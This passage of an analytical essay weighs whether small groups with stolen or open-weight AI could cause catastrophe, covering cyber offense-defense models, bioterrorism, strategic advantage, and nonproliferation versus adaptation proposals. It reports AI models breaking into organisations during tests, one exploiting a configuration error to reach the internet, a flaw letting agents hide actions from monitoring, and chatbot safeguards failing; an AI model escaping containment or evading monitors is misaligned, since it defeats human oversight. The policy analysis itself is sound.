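When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same ones. Later the defender benefits, because few flaws remain that the defender hasn't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. If AI lets everyone find flaws more easily, it has the same effect as more effort, so it may make software less secure before it makes it more secure. The second column also shows that even a defender with a tenfold advantage is exposed at middle levels of effort.

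It is unclear where the world stands on this curve. When AISI let AI models search a copy of its systems, they found problems worth fixing, so even a careful organisation was well short of the end. The curve also comes from a simple model, which assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, that flaws don't get harder to find, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Relaxing the last assumption helps defenders, since two sides with similar AI tools may find the same flaws. But the model also favours defenders by treating a flaw as harmless as soon as they find it, when a hospital may take months to install the fix.

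Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four properties that together produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers one point can stop an attack there. With enough investment, the defender can cover every point. Lower investment leaves gaps that an attacker can exploit. The attack succeeds to some degree if it gets through at any point, and otherwise fails.

Missile defence probably lacks the second property, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. Suppose the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, 4% of the missiles get through, which is 0.4 out of ten or four out of a hundred. Each time both sides increase their weapons tenfold, ten times as many missiles get through.

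Some theorists count the advantage of moving first as part of the balance between attack and defence, but Garfinkel and Dafoe exclude it as a separate matter. A defence may therefore be much cheaper than the attack it is meant to stop and still fail because nobody built it in time.

### What 30,000 agents are worth

Defenders have more AI to call on than a small group does. Anthropic reported in 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. A group with $1 million could run about 1,540 copies of a stolen model continuously for 30 days, at the price and speed in RAND's 2024 estimates, so the agents on that platform would outnumber the group's by about 19 to 1. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's agents may often be idle and prices have changed, but it also leaves out the AI systems of other developers and governments.

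Most of those 30,000 agents presumably don't work on defense. If 1% of them worked on security, that would be 300, or about a fifth of the number the group could run. The defenders' advantage depends on how many agents they can move to a new task after detecting an attack, and how quickly. Anthropic could probably redirect its agents within hours, but it has no authority to install their fixes in a hospital or a power station.

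The group can also choose where to attack. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model, which is about invasions, attackers break through by concentrating their forces while defenders spread theirs along the whole front. If the defenders divided 30,000 agents equally among 1,000 possible targets, each target would have 30 agents against the attacker's 1,540. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because one software fix can protect thousands of organisations at once. It is much more accurate for targets with unusual or custom-built systems.

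Even against a 19-to-1 advantage, the attacker still makes some discoveries. In the model of software flaws, a defender with *k* times the attacker's effort faces at most *N*/(4*k*) zero days, where *N* is the number of flaws. With 10,000 flaws and *k* = 19, that is about 130, and the group may need only one good one. Generous and colleagues make a related point about AI research in general, which is that if checking whether an idea works takes few resources, it is worth making huge numbers of attempts that each have a tiny chance of success. The side with the most computing power will usually find the most, but its rival may still find something.

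### Whether biology favours the attacker

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warned Congress in June 2026 that AI was making it too easy to create biological weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). A month later, two of the three companies signed Huang's letter supporting open models. These two companies may think that open models help cyber defence enough to outweigh the biological risk, or that other measures can deal with that risk.

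The argument that biology favours the attacker is largely about time. A contagious disease spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to reach people through factories and clinics. If infected people feel well at first, *d* is long. Generous and colleagues say AI could make it very difficult to trace the origin of some weapons, including biological weapons with long latencies, and someone who doesn't expect to be caught has less reason to hold back. They also describe a deep reluctance to spend money on protection against threats that may never appear, so defenders may start with little ready. They admit they have found no satisfactory response to wide access, since safeguards on AI models are brittle, open models are close behind the leading ones, and no country controls what others release.

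Delay is unusually harmful in an outbreak, because the number of new cases multiplies with every round of infection. If it doubles every five days and nothing slows the spread, one case leads to a round of 16 new cases after 20 days, about 16,000 after 70 days and 268 million after 140. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home. But the calculation is also the best argument for giving defenders AI, because halving a 140-day delay would cut the 268 million to about 16,000, whereas halving the delay in repairing a single computer network would help far less.

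Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and it is an open question whether their optimism about the long run applies to disease. Vaccines alone probably don't have the second property, since nobody can prepare one for every possible disease. Clean indoor air and good protective equipment come closer, because they work against many airborne diseases without anyone having to identify the disease first. A country that put them in place widely before an attack would also slow the spread, which would give everyone more time to detect the disease and respond. But it would have to pay for them in advance, and Generous and colleagues doubt governments will do that.

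As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues saw no sign that AI let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival, though they thought this might reflect only the current state of the technology.

Alexander replied in 2026 that there will be a warning. He notes that the median death toll of the non-state attacks listed in Wikipedia's article on bioterrorism incidents is zero, and that the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale up. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, so an attack that would have killed one person will kill two. He thinks governments are bad at preparing but quick to react (some would say overreact), and he expects them to ban open-weight models after the first such attack.

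He also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. Going from one to the other takes about nine doublings, or three years if AI's effect doubled every four months. If attempts happened at random, once every two years on average, the chance of no attempt in those three years would be *e*^(−1.5), or about 22%. If AI's effect doubled every two months, the chance would be about 47%. These rates are invented, but they show that the warning could easily fail to come. But Alexander thinks AI would make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone will probably alarm governments first.

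The effect of AI may not grow so smoothly either. If AI becomes useful at about the same time for every stage that defeated Aum Shinrikyo, the danger could rise too steeply for small attacks to give much warning. The first small attack would also serve as a warning only if someone recognised that the attackers had used AI.

A ban would still come too late for the models people had already downloaded, but it could limit how dangerous later attacks became by stopping developers from releasing better ones. Alexander's plan would work well if the best open-weight model at that point could only double an attack's effect, but if it could already be used to cause a pandemic, the government would have to rely on whatever defences it had built before the warning.

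## Would first use prevent a safe alternative?

A group that strikes before anyone can respond could prevent a safe alternative in three ways. It could take over the world and forbid work on one, kill the people or destroy the institutions or computers that the work needs, or frighten governments into shutting down, seizing or militarising AI development. A takeover would require a decisive strategic advantage, but a much smaller attack might be enough to frighten a government.

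### Taking over

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an AI project gets a decisive strategic advantage if its lead over the next project is big enough, and that a faster takeoff makes the lead bigger (summarized in *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's 2014 reading guide to the relevant chapter). He looked at six technologies that the superpowers considered strategic, including the atomic bomb, and estimated that the runner-up was between one month and five years behind. With a one-month lead, a project would finish before anyone else started if AI went from human level to vastly superhuman in days, but several projects would probably go through the change together if it took decades.

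A takeoff of intermediate speed may or may not give the leading project a decisive advantage. Bostrom imagines one that lasts a year, with the runner-up six months behind. The leader's AI takes nine months to start contributing more to its own improvement than everybody else does, and another three to become a strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the runner-up's AI is still three months away from contributing that much to its own improvement.

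The example works because growth speeds up. If capability simply doubles every four months, a project four months ahead is always twice as capable as its rival. Suppose instead that capability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date and *T* is the date at which the curve would become infinite. A leader who is *L* months ahead is then

1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*)

times as capable. With *L* = 4, this is 1.2 twenty months before *T* and 5 one month before it. Real growth would slow down at some point because of physical limits, but the leader might already have won.

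Accelerating growth favours whoever is ahead when it begins, and a group with an open-weight model is probably four to eight months behind. A group that steals the leading model starts with the same model as its developer, but the developer has far more computers and engineers to improve it.

Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to the reading guide, argued that the rest of the world normally overtakes small groups with a new technology because it does more research. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same reasoning, a group with $1 million would need a ten-million-fold increase.

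A commenter objected that a project that can steal from the world or defeat its armies doesn't have to outproduce it. Christiano conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but he expected the world to be prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. He wrote this in 2014, and the AI-driven breaches of 2026 suggest that preparations are far from complete.

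Another commenter pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. A group with a powerful AI could look for allies too, but a sect that wants the world to end would probably attract fewer than a conqueror who offers a share of the spoils.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a soft takeoff, which he describes as roughly the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times. At 100 times, a four-month lead equals about 33 years of industrial progress. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. If he is right, governments and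 leading developers have more reason to worry about each other, but a group that is behind is no better off.

Alexander doubted that anyone would control the first superintelligence, and a thief is less likely to control it than the developer is. A group that releases a system nobody can control doesn't gain power, although the system might prevent people from ever building a safe one. If the thief can control the system, the developer very probably can too, since it has the same weights and better engineers. In that case the developer already has something close to a safe alternative, and the outcome depends on who uses their copy first.

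The group's best chance is that the system happens to obey, although nobody has good reason to expect that. A reckless group could use such a system immediately, whereas a careful developer would keep testing it. One commenter doubted that the United States would have accepted a 50% chance of destruction in return for a 50% chance of ruling the world, but a group that doesn't mind dying might accept those odds.

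### Destruction and lasting loss

Destruction requires much less control, because a weapon can cause harm even if nobody controls it after its release. The most relevant scenario is "21st Century Visigoths", from Samuel Martin's report on the misuse of transformative AI (Center on Long-Term Risk, October 2024). In it, AI makes cheap and destructive weapons available faster than governments can build defences. Persuasion tools help terrorists recruit technical experts and keep them committed. A cell with few resources then releases a disease that kills more than half of humanity within months. Many governments collapse, and billions of people still have the means to carry out another such attack.

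Martin gives this scenario 5 out of 10 for plausibility and 8 out of 10 for severity. A severity of 10 would mean certain existential catastrophe, which he defines as humanity irreversibly losing its long-term potential. The scores are first impressions and assume a world ten to twenty years from now in which most of the economy uses AI. The 5 does not mean a 50% probability, since Martin warns readers not to assume that even a scenario he rates 7 is more likely than not.

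The severity score is high mainly because of what could follow the attack. Even if civilisation survives the first attack, people may lose the ability to stop the weapons from spreading or to build defences, and anyone who tries to rebuild will face the same cheap weapons. Martin did not give a higher score, because few people want to kill everyone and a single attack by a weak group probably wouldn't cause extinction. He also found no widely available technology that could cause a global catastrophe without its users running short of materials. He thought the scenario might be too pessimistic about defence, since governments would have strong reasons to restrict such obviously dangerous capabilities, especially after a warning.

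For computing power, it is possible to work out roughly how a catastrophe differs from a lasting loss. Suppose an attack destroys a fraction *f* of the computing power available for AI, and the remainder then grows *g*-fold a year. The time needed to get back to the old level is

ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln *g* years.

The computing power used to train the best models has recently grown fivefold a year. At that rate, making up a 90% loss would take 1.4 years. If a shattered economy could only double its computing power every two years, recovery would take 6.6 years. In either case, a safe alternative would be delayed but still possible. At that slower rate, however, computing power would never return to its old level if a similar attack happened every six years. A series of smaller attacks could therefore prevent a safe alternative, but a single attack would have to be extraordinarily destructive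 to do so.

People and institutions are harder to replace than computers, but several companies in at least two countries know how to build frontier models, and a group would have to ruin all of them to prevent a safe alternative. A disease that killed half of humanity at random would leave about half the specialists alive, though many of them would have to put more urgent work ahead of AI research.

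Destruction on this scale would also delay dangerous AI, because nobody could train a more powerful unsafe model if they couldn't train a safe one. But people could still run weights they had already downloaded wherever they had chips and electricity. Survivors might be left with the models that made the attack possible and no means of training better ones.

### When governments react

Even an attack far too small to end civilisation could provoke governments into restricting AI. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues that terrorists are most likely to use AI to improve attacks with guns and explosives. He thinks a major attack like this could lead to heavy-handed rules, such as compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models, which would hold back American developers and benefit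 China.

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have been privately planning for a political revolt after a catastrophe, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report from October. They think the most likely trigger is a cyber attack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, although OpenAI said it didn't treat any scenario in its exercises as inevitable.

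The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November elections and would respond to such an event by trying to shut AI down. They expected this to be difficult because the economy depends heavily on investment in AI, Congress understands the technology poorly, and people can already download capable open-weight models. Some Democrats have proposed a pause or a ban on superintelligence. A compulsory kill switch has support from both parties, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system.

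The reaction to the incidents of 2026 was much milder. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, wrote in August that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. President Trump meanwhile vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

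Others demanded much more. Ackerman called for public ownership of AI companies in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Neither demand has become law. However, a Mint column, *Anthropic isn't the end of man*, quotes a journalist who thinks government intervention is making it harder for Anthropic to release its best models.

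These events are weak evidence of what would follow a terrorist attack. The developers' own agents caused the incidents by accident, the damage was limited, and the companies chose to pause. A government faced with thousands of deaths might act very differently.

A pause could prevent a safe alternative if only careful developers observe it. If they stop for *P* months while the makers of open-weight models continue at the same pace, their lead falls from *L* to *L* − *P* months. OpenAI's 11-day pause would reduce a four-month lead to about 3.6 months. A pause of four to eight months could eliminate the lead, and the next frontier model might then come from a developer that publishes its weights. A partial ban could therefore do more damage than a complete one, which would also stop the careless developers.

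Martin's "2084" takes this idea much further. After some high-profile accidents, Western countries ban large training runs, while China continues and eventually conquers the world. Martin considers the conquest the least plausible step. In "Freedom in Security", a Western alliance responds to AI accidents and the threat of terrorism with surveillance that becomes permanent and totalitarian. Its government might well have an AI system that does exactly what its makers intend, so an attack could leave an alternative that is safe in this narrow sense but serves a government nobody can remove.

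Government control might protect models better against theft, but the secrecy would keep out people who could find mistakes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A military programme might never have given the evaluators the access they needed to find these weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators haven't verified this.

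An attack might instead speed up work on safety. OpenAI used its pause to have teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, went back to the OpenAI job he had recently left, to work on safety and security, according to Mint. A Democratic aide told Axios that Congress had cooperated during COVID and the 2008 financial crisis. At least for small shocks, the events of 2026 are better evidence for faster safety work than for a shutdown. However, much of the work went into containing AI systems, which is only part of making sure they do what people intend.

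### When many people can build unsafe AI

A safe alternative could also come too late even if no attack prevented it. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) imagines that a very large number of people can build a dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She had noticed that large organisations made most of the progress in AI, but smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. In her scenario, a malicious group could cause a disaster, but so could many other people, including some who mean no harm.

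She thinks this is most likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. Evidence from 2026 suggests that it is, because OpenAI could build highly capable agents before it could reliably contain them. That evidence isn't conclusive, since customers want systems that follow instructions, which gives developers a commercial reason to solve part of the problem.

Another of Bergal's conditions is that AI progress depends mainly on better software and much less on computing power. If it does, a small group with a good idea or a stolen technique could make a lot of progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from additional computing. If that is right, a group that can't buy more chips loses half of the progress immediately.

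What remains depends on whether AI can improve its own software without more computers. Research takes both labour and computing power for experiments. As *Estimating the substitutability between compute and* explains, if neither is much use without the other, then even AI that makes itself better at research will end up waiting for experiments. Economists often describe such a relationship with a formula like

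pace = (½*M*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *M* is research labour, *C* is computing power, and both are 1 for a leading developer today. The lower *ρ* is, the harder it is to replace one with the other. When *ρ* is negative, even unlimited labour can't raise the pace above 2^(−1/*ρ*) × *C*.

| *ρ* | Highest pace with a leading developer's computing power | Highest pace with a thousandth of it |
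|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 1.02 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 0.032 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 0.004 |

The middle row agrees with Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which gives a ceiling of about 30 times the current pace for *ρ* = −0.2. At that value, a group with a thousandth of a leading developer's computing power could never improve its software at more than about 3% of the developer's present pace. At −0.1, it could at most match the developer's present pace. Both figures overstate what the group could do, because AI researchers also need computing power to run.

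Nobody knows the right value of *ρ*, and the formula itself may be wrong. A more practical question, raised in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether improvements found in small models also work in large ones. If the most important ones help only at large scale, small groups will struggle to find them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of such changes. But it argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and correcting this makes a rapid software-driven takeoff look more likely. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have argued that the whole debate is based on unreliable data and needs experiments.

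For now, the cost of computing power makes it very unlikely that many people could train an AGI from scratch. But Bergal was writing about people who build their own systems, and a group with open weights can skip that step.

Bergal also considers the case where individuals' computing power grows quickly and unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI. If the first AGI costs $1 billion to train, and the cost falls as fast as it did for image recognition, the cost will reach $1 million in about 5.4 years. Careful developers would have roughly that long before many small groups could train their own, provided that nobody released the weights sooner. The condition about unsafe AGI looks closer to being true, since removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is already cheap, and nobody knows a similarly cheap way to make a model reliably safe.

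Her last condition is that organisations are bad at keeping software secret, because their security is poor or attackers are willing to use extortion, so nobody can get far ahead. When she wrote, researchers had strong norms of openness, and she feared that developers would keep publishing because secrecy makes it harder to recruit. The leading American developers have since become much more secretive about their models and methods. But they are only months ahead of open-weight models, so this condition still partly holds.

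Bergal mentions a related case in which safe AGI comes first but cannot protect people from unsafe AGI built soon afterwards. This may be the more realistic case, because a safe system would still need factories and clinics to protect people from a new disease.

### The pressure to hurry

Worrying about these scenarios could make them more likely. A careful developer who fears that a terrorist or a reckless rival will get there first has a reason to cut testing short. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* warns that races between companies or countries could encourage them to deploy dangerous capabilities quickly. Fear can also lead a developer to strike first. In Martin's "Authoritarian Pivotal Act", a company secretly builds a controllable superintelligence and takes over the world because it fears that rivals will do the same. The government it sets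 up to prevent dangerous AGI becomes permanent and oppressive.

The best reply is that hurrying doesn't help much against a group that depends on the leader's own work. Let *s* be the number of months the leader needs to make a newly dangerous system safe, and let *L* be the number of months before the group obtains a comparable one. The leader is in time if

*s* < *L*.

If the leader reaches the dangerous capability three months sooner, a thief or a follower will probably get it three months sooner too, so *L* stays the same. But if the leader saved those three months by postponing safety work, *s* is three months longer. With *s* = 6 and *L* = 4, the leader is two months late. Postponing the safety work raises *s* to 9 and makes the leader five months late. If *s* stayed at 6, better security that extended *L* to seven months would leave the leader a month to spare.

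*The free world must prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that "every month of lead will matter for safety too" and that the greatest risks come in a tight race. This supports having a lead, which a developer can lengthen by protecting its secrets, without training its next model any faster. The lead only helps with safety if the developer is willing to use it for testing. Hurrying makes more sense against a rival that can build its own system and won't slow down whatever the leader does. A few states and companies fit that description, but hardly any terrorist groups do.

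## Deny access or prepare for its spread: the main proposals

Better security, which lengthens a developer's lead, is also part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes different policies for states and for terrorists. States would deter each other, because any country that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project with anything from a covert cyber attack to a strike on its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

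Deterrence requires an opponent that can be targeted and has something to lose. A government that trains frontier models has large data centres and a country to protect. A group that runs a downloaded model on a few dozen rented chips has neither, and a sect that wants the world to end has little to fear from retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore propose keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands, which they call nonproliferation. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, published a criticism of the proposal in 2025, soon after it appeared. Her article, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, lists the three measures the proposal involves: control of chips, protection of weights, and safeguards on models.

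### Chips, weights and safeguards

Controlling chips means tracking where advanced chips are to keep them from the wrong buyers. This mainly affects the acquisition condition, because a group without thousands of chips can't train a frontier model. It also limits strategic effect, because a group with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a stolen or downloaded model.

Export controls do little against a group that needs only a few copies of an AI system, because a few dozen chips are easy to hide. Toner says the controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. Nor would they stop people from retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says this retraining costs hundreds of dollars, or a few thousand at most.

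Protecting weights also affects acquisition. It is probably the most effective of the three measures against a small group acting alone, since RAND's security level 3 (SL3) should keep out nearly all such groups. But a group doesn't need to steal a model whose weights are public, and open-weight models trail the best ones by only four to eight months. Good security therefore delays acquisition by about that long, unless developers also delay the release of open models.

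Safeguards affect whether a group controls a model, because even a group with an account or its own copy can't get what it wants from a model that refuses. If the developer runs the model, monitoring may also expose the group before it attacks, giving others more time to respond. The evidence on safeguards is discouraging. In the US government's covert test, the safeguards on all four chatbots failed within 12 hours. The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the information in the attack plans wasn't new, but that the chatbots put it together in hours rather than weeks or months, though GAO did not measure this gain in speed.

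Safeguards may still matter more than chip controls against ordinary terrorism. CSIS expects extremists to use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, and much of that software runs on companies' own computers, where the companies can apply safeguards.

The measures have to cover every route to a model, because a group needs only one. Suppose a group could train a model, steal one, download one or misuse an account, and policy has an independent 90% chance of blocking each route. The chance of blocking all four is 0.9^4, or about 66%. If anyone can download a model good enough for the group's plan, the chance is zero, however well policy blocks the other three routes.

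### The comparison with nuclear and chemical weapons

States have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. Lauren Kahn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argue that AI has no equivalent. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare the nuclear regime to an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere.

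Of the inputs needed to build a powerful AI system, advanced chips come closest to being controllable, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced chips to China despite export controls, Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

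Controls on chemical weapons also depend on materials, and Aum Shinrikyo made its work harder by avoiding legitimate suppliers. A model's weights can be copied from another person who has them, without a supplier.

Kahn and Horowitz also point out that AI has far more legitimate uses than nuclear technology, so society loses more when it is restricted. They note that training more physicists can also help a country get weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. That comparison is less convincing when applied to terrorists. A doctorate takes years, and a physicist can refuse to help a sect or report it to the police. Copying a model is much faster, and a model without safeguards probably won't refuse to help or alert the police.

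Kahn and Horowitz's last objection is that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This seems right for most military competition, where an outdated model leaves an army at a disadvantage. But it doesn't cover every danger from terrorists. If a model can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen, it remains as dangerous after a better model appears, unless somebody has used the better model, or the extra time, to build a defence. Kahn and Horowitz also accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they consider this unproven.

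They would rather build on standards bodies, such as those for aviation and medicines. These bodies could set rules for developers and for sites that host models. A terrorist group would ignore the rules, but it might find fewer dangerous models to download.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation. She agrees that advanced AI could make very harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that the world can't yet reliably prevent them. She disagrees that the only remedy is to indefinitely prevent such models from spreading.

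She distinguishes two aims that policymakers often confuse: controlling the frontier, meaning whichever models are best at the time, and controlling a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid. Frontier models get more expensive to build every year, so regulators can concentrate on a few huge projects, whereas models with a fixed capability get cheaper, so regulators have to watch more and more people.

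Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips at first, and better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, the rate RAND cited. After five years, the same training would take about 55 chips. Toner asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way. Eventually, inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

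Her alternative is to prepare for attackers' use of an AI capability before it spreads. She calls the time available for this the adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available.

Let *F* be the number of months from the forecast to the first frontier model with the capability. With a capability lag of *L* months, the buffer lasts *F* + *L* months, and a group that waits for an open-weight model then needs a further *p* + *e* months to prepare and attack. If defenders need *D* months and start as soon as the forecast is clear, they are in time when

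*D* < *F* + *L* + *p* + *e*.

With *F* = 6, *L* = 6 and *p* + *e* = 6, defenders have 18 months. A defence that takes two years to build would be six months late. Each extra month of *F* or *L* gives defenders another month, and Toner wants to increase both. Uplift trials and better forecasts would start the buffer earlier, and temporarily holding back new open-weight capabilities would make it end later. She therefore supports nonproliferation as long as it is limited and gives time for other work.

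Toner offers the following measures as examples, and says that she is not an expert in either field.

| Field | What people would do during the buffer | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Warn operators of power, water and similar systems, and help them improve their security | Fewer easy targets |
| Cyber | Use the best models to build defensive software and install it widely | Protection before attackers have equally good models |
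| Cyber | Plan how the whole economy would recover from a major attack | Less lasting damage |
| Biology | Screen orders for synthetic DNA and other key services and materials | More time and difficulty for the attacker |
| Biology | Develop vaccines and drugs that work against many diseases, and the capacity to make them | Faster treatment |
| Biology | Stockpile protective equipment | Slower spread |
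| Biology | Expand disease monitoring | Earlier detection |

Many of these measures work without AI. Toner thinks defenders with a better model can sometimes counter attackers with a weaker one, but she regards this as only part of the plan. Masks, for example, still have to be bought and stockpiled, however good the defenders' model is.

Some of this work has begun. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to a small alliance of defenders, the United States has new rules on orders for synthetic DNA, and Britain is setting up its biosecurity lab. But Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already started for AI that helps beginners make known pathogens. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having a similar capability, and if open models trail in biology as they do elsewhere, one will match it in the first half of 2027. That would make the buffer about two years, most of which has passed. Two years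 is long enough to stockpile masks, but probably too short to develop a universal flu vaccine and make enough of it.

Toner admits that her strategy might fail. A new technique might suddenly improve the hacking ability of models that people have already downloaded, or operators of critical systems might find their security too hard to improve. If AI advances so quickly that several new dangers arrive within a few years, she is pessimistic about the world's chances. She also doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that try to take over, because people have no experience with anything comparable.

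She may disagree with many supporters of nonproliferation less than it seems, because when she questions them, they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as she reads it, proposes keeping dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. The need for this depends largely on whether defenders can ever catch up. Good defences against hacking might make a permanent ban pointless, but even a delay of several years might only postpone disaster if nobody could detect or treat a disease in time.

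### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers a technology against which no such preparation is enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. The laws of physics happen to make nuclear weapons difficult to build, but scientists could not have known this before they did the research.

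Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point face near-certain devastation unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and no global authority can reliably solve problems that require states to cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that at least a few would use a weapon even if it destroyed them too. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world economic output falls by more than half for over a decade.

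If anyone could use such a weapon, the police would have to stop almost every attempt. Suppose that 800 people, or one in ten million, would try to destroy the world, and that the police stop each of them with an independent probability *s*. The chance of stopping them all is

*s*^800.

At *s* = 99%, this is only 0.03%. For a 90% chance that nobody succeeds, *s* would have to be about 99.987%. Keeping the weapon scarce would make this much easier to achieve. If only eight of the 800 could obtain it, a 98.7% probability of stopping each one would give the same 90% chance.

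Ordinary policing falls far short of this, so Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would intervene when something looked dangerous. Global governance would also be necessary, because a group could otherwise work in a country without such a system. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He also acknowledges that such surveillance could go badly wrong.

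Governments already have part of this technology. Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), a Brazilian article on CSIS's study of AI and terrorism, reports that AI lets states process more phone calls, drone and satellite images, and biometric data. Intelligence agencies use it to predict the targets, places and times of attacks. The article also mentions the risks of mistakes and of harm to privacy and civil rights.

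Because dangerous people are so rare, even an accurate surveillance system would flag mostly innocent people. If 800 of the world's eight billion people were dangerous, a system that watched everyone, caught 99% of the dangerous people, and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag 792 dangerous people and about eight million innocent ones. Only about one in 10,000 of those flagged would be dangerous. Police couldn't investigate them all quickly, and locking them up as a precaution would be a grave injustice.

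Even a panopticon that made no mistakes could be abused. The cameras that catch a terrorist can also identify journalists, dissidents and strike organisers, and whoever controls the system can use it to stay in power. People can sometimes flee a police state or get help from abroad, but neither would be possible under a global one. If permanent tyranny were as bad as devastation, the panopticon would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of devastation by more than it increased the chance of tyranny. Nobody has a good estimate of how much it would change either risk.

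Toner objects to permanent nonproliferation on related grounds. She thinks it would damage freedom and still fail to stop the spread. She writes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution, and she wants those who don't support it to say so clearly.

Preventive policing can also be much narrower than putting cameras in homes. For example, a developer can monitor conversations with its AI for signs of an attack. This still raises questions about privacy, but users can switch to another service and courts can limit what the developer passes to the police. However, terrorists can also switch, or download a model. If downloadable models became dangerous enough, governments would have to choose between monitoring private computers and relying on whatever defences they had built.

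### An attack investigated in advance

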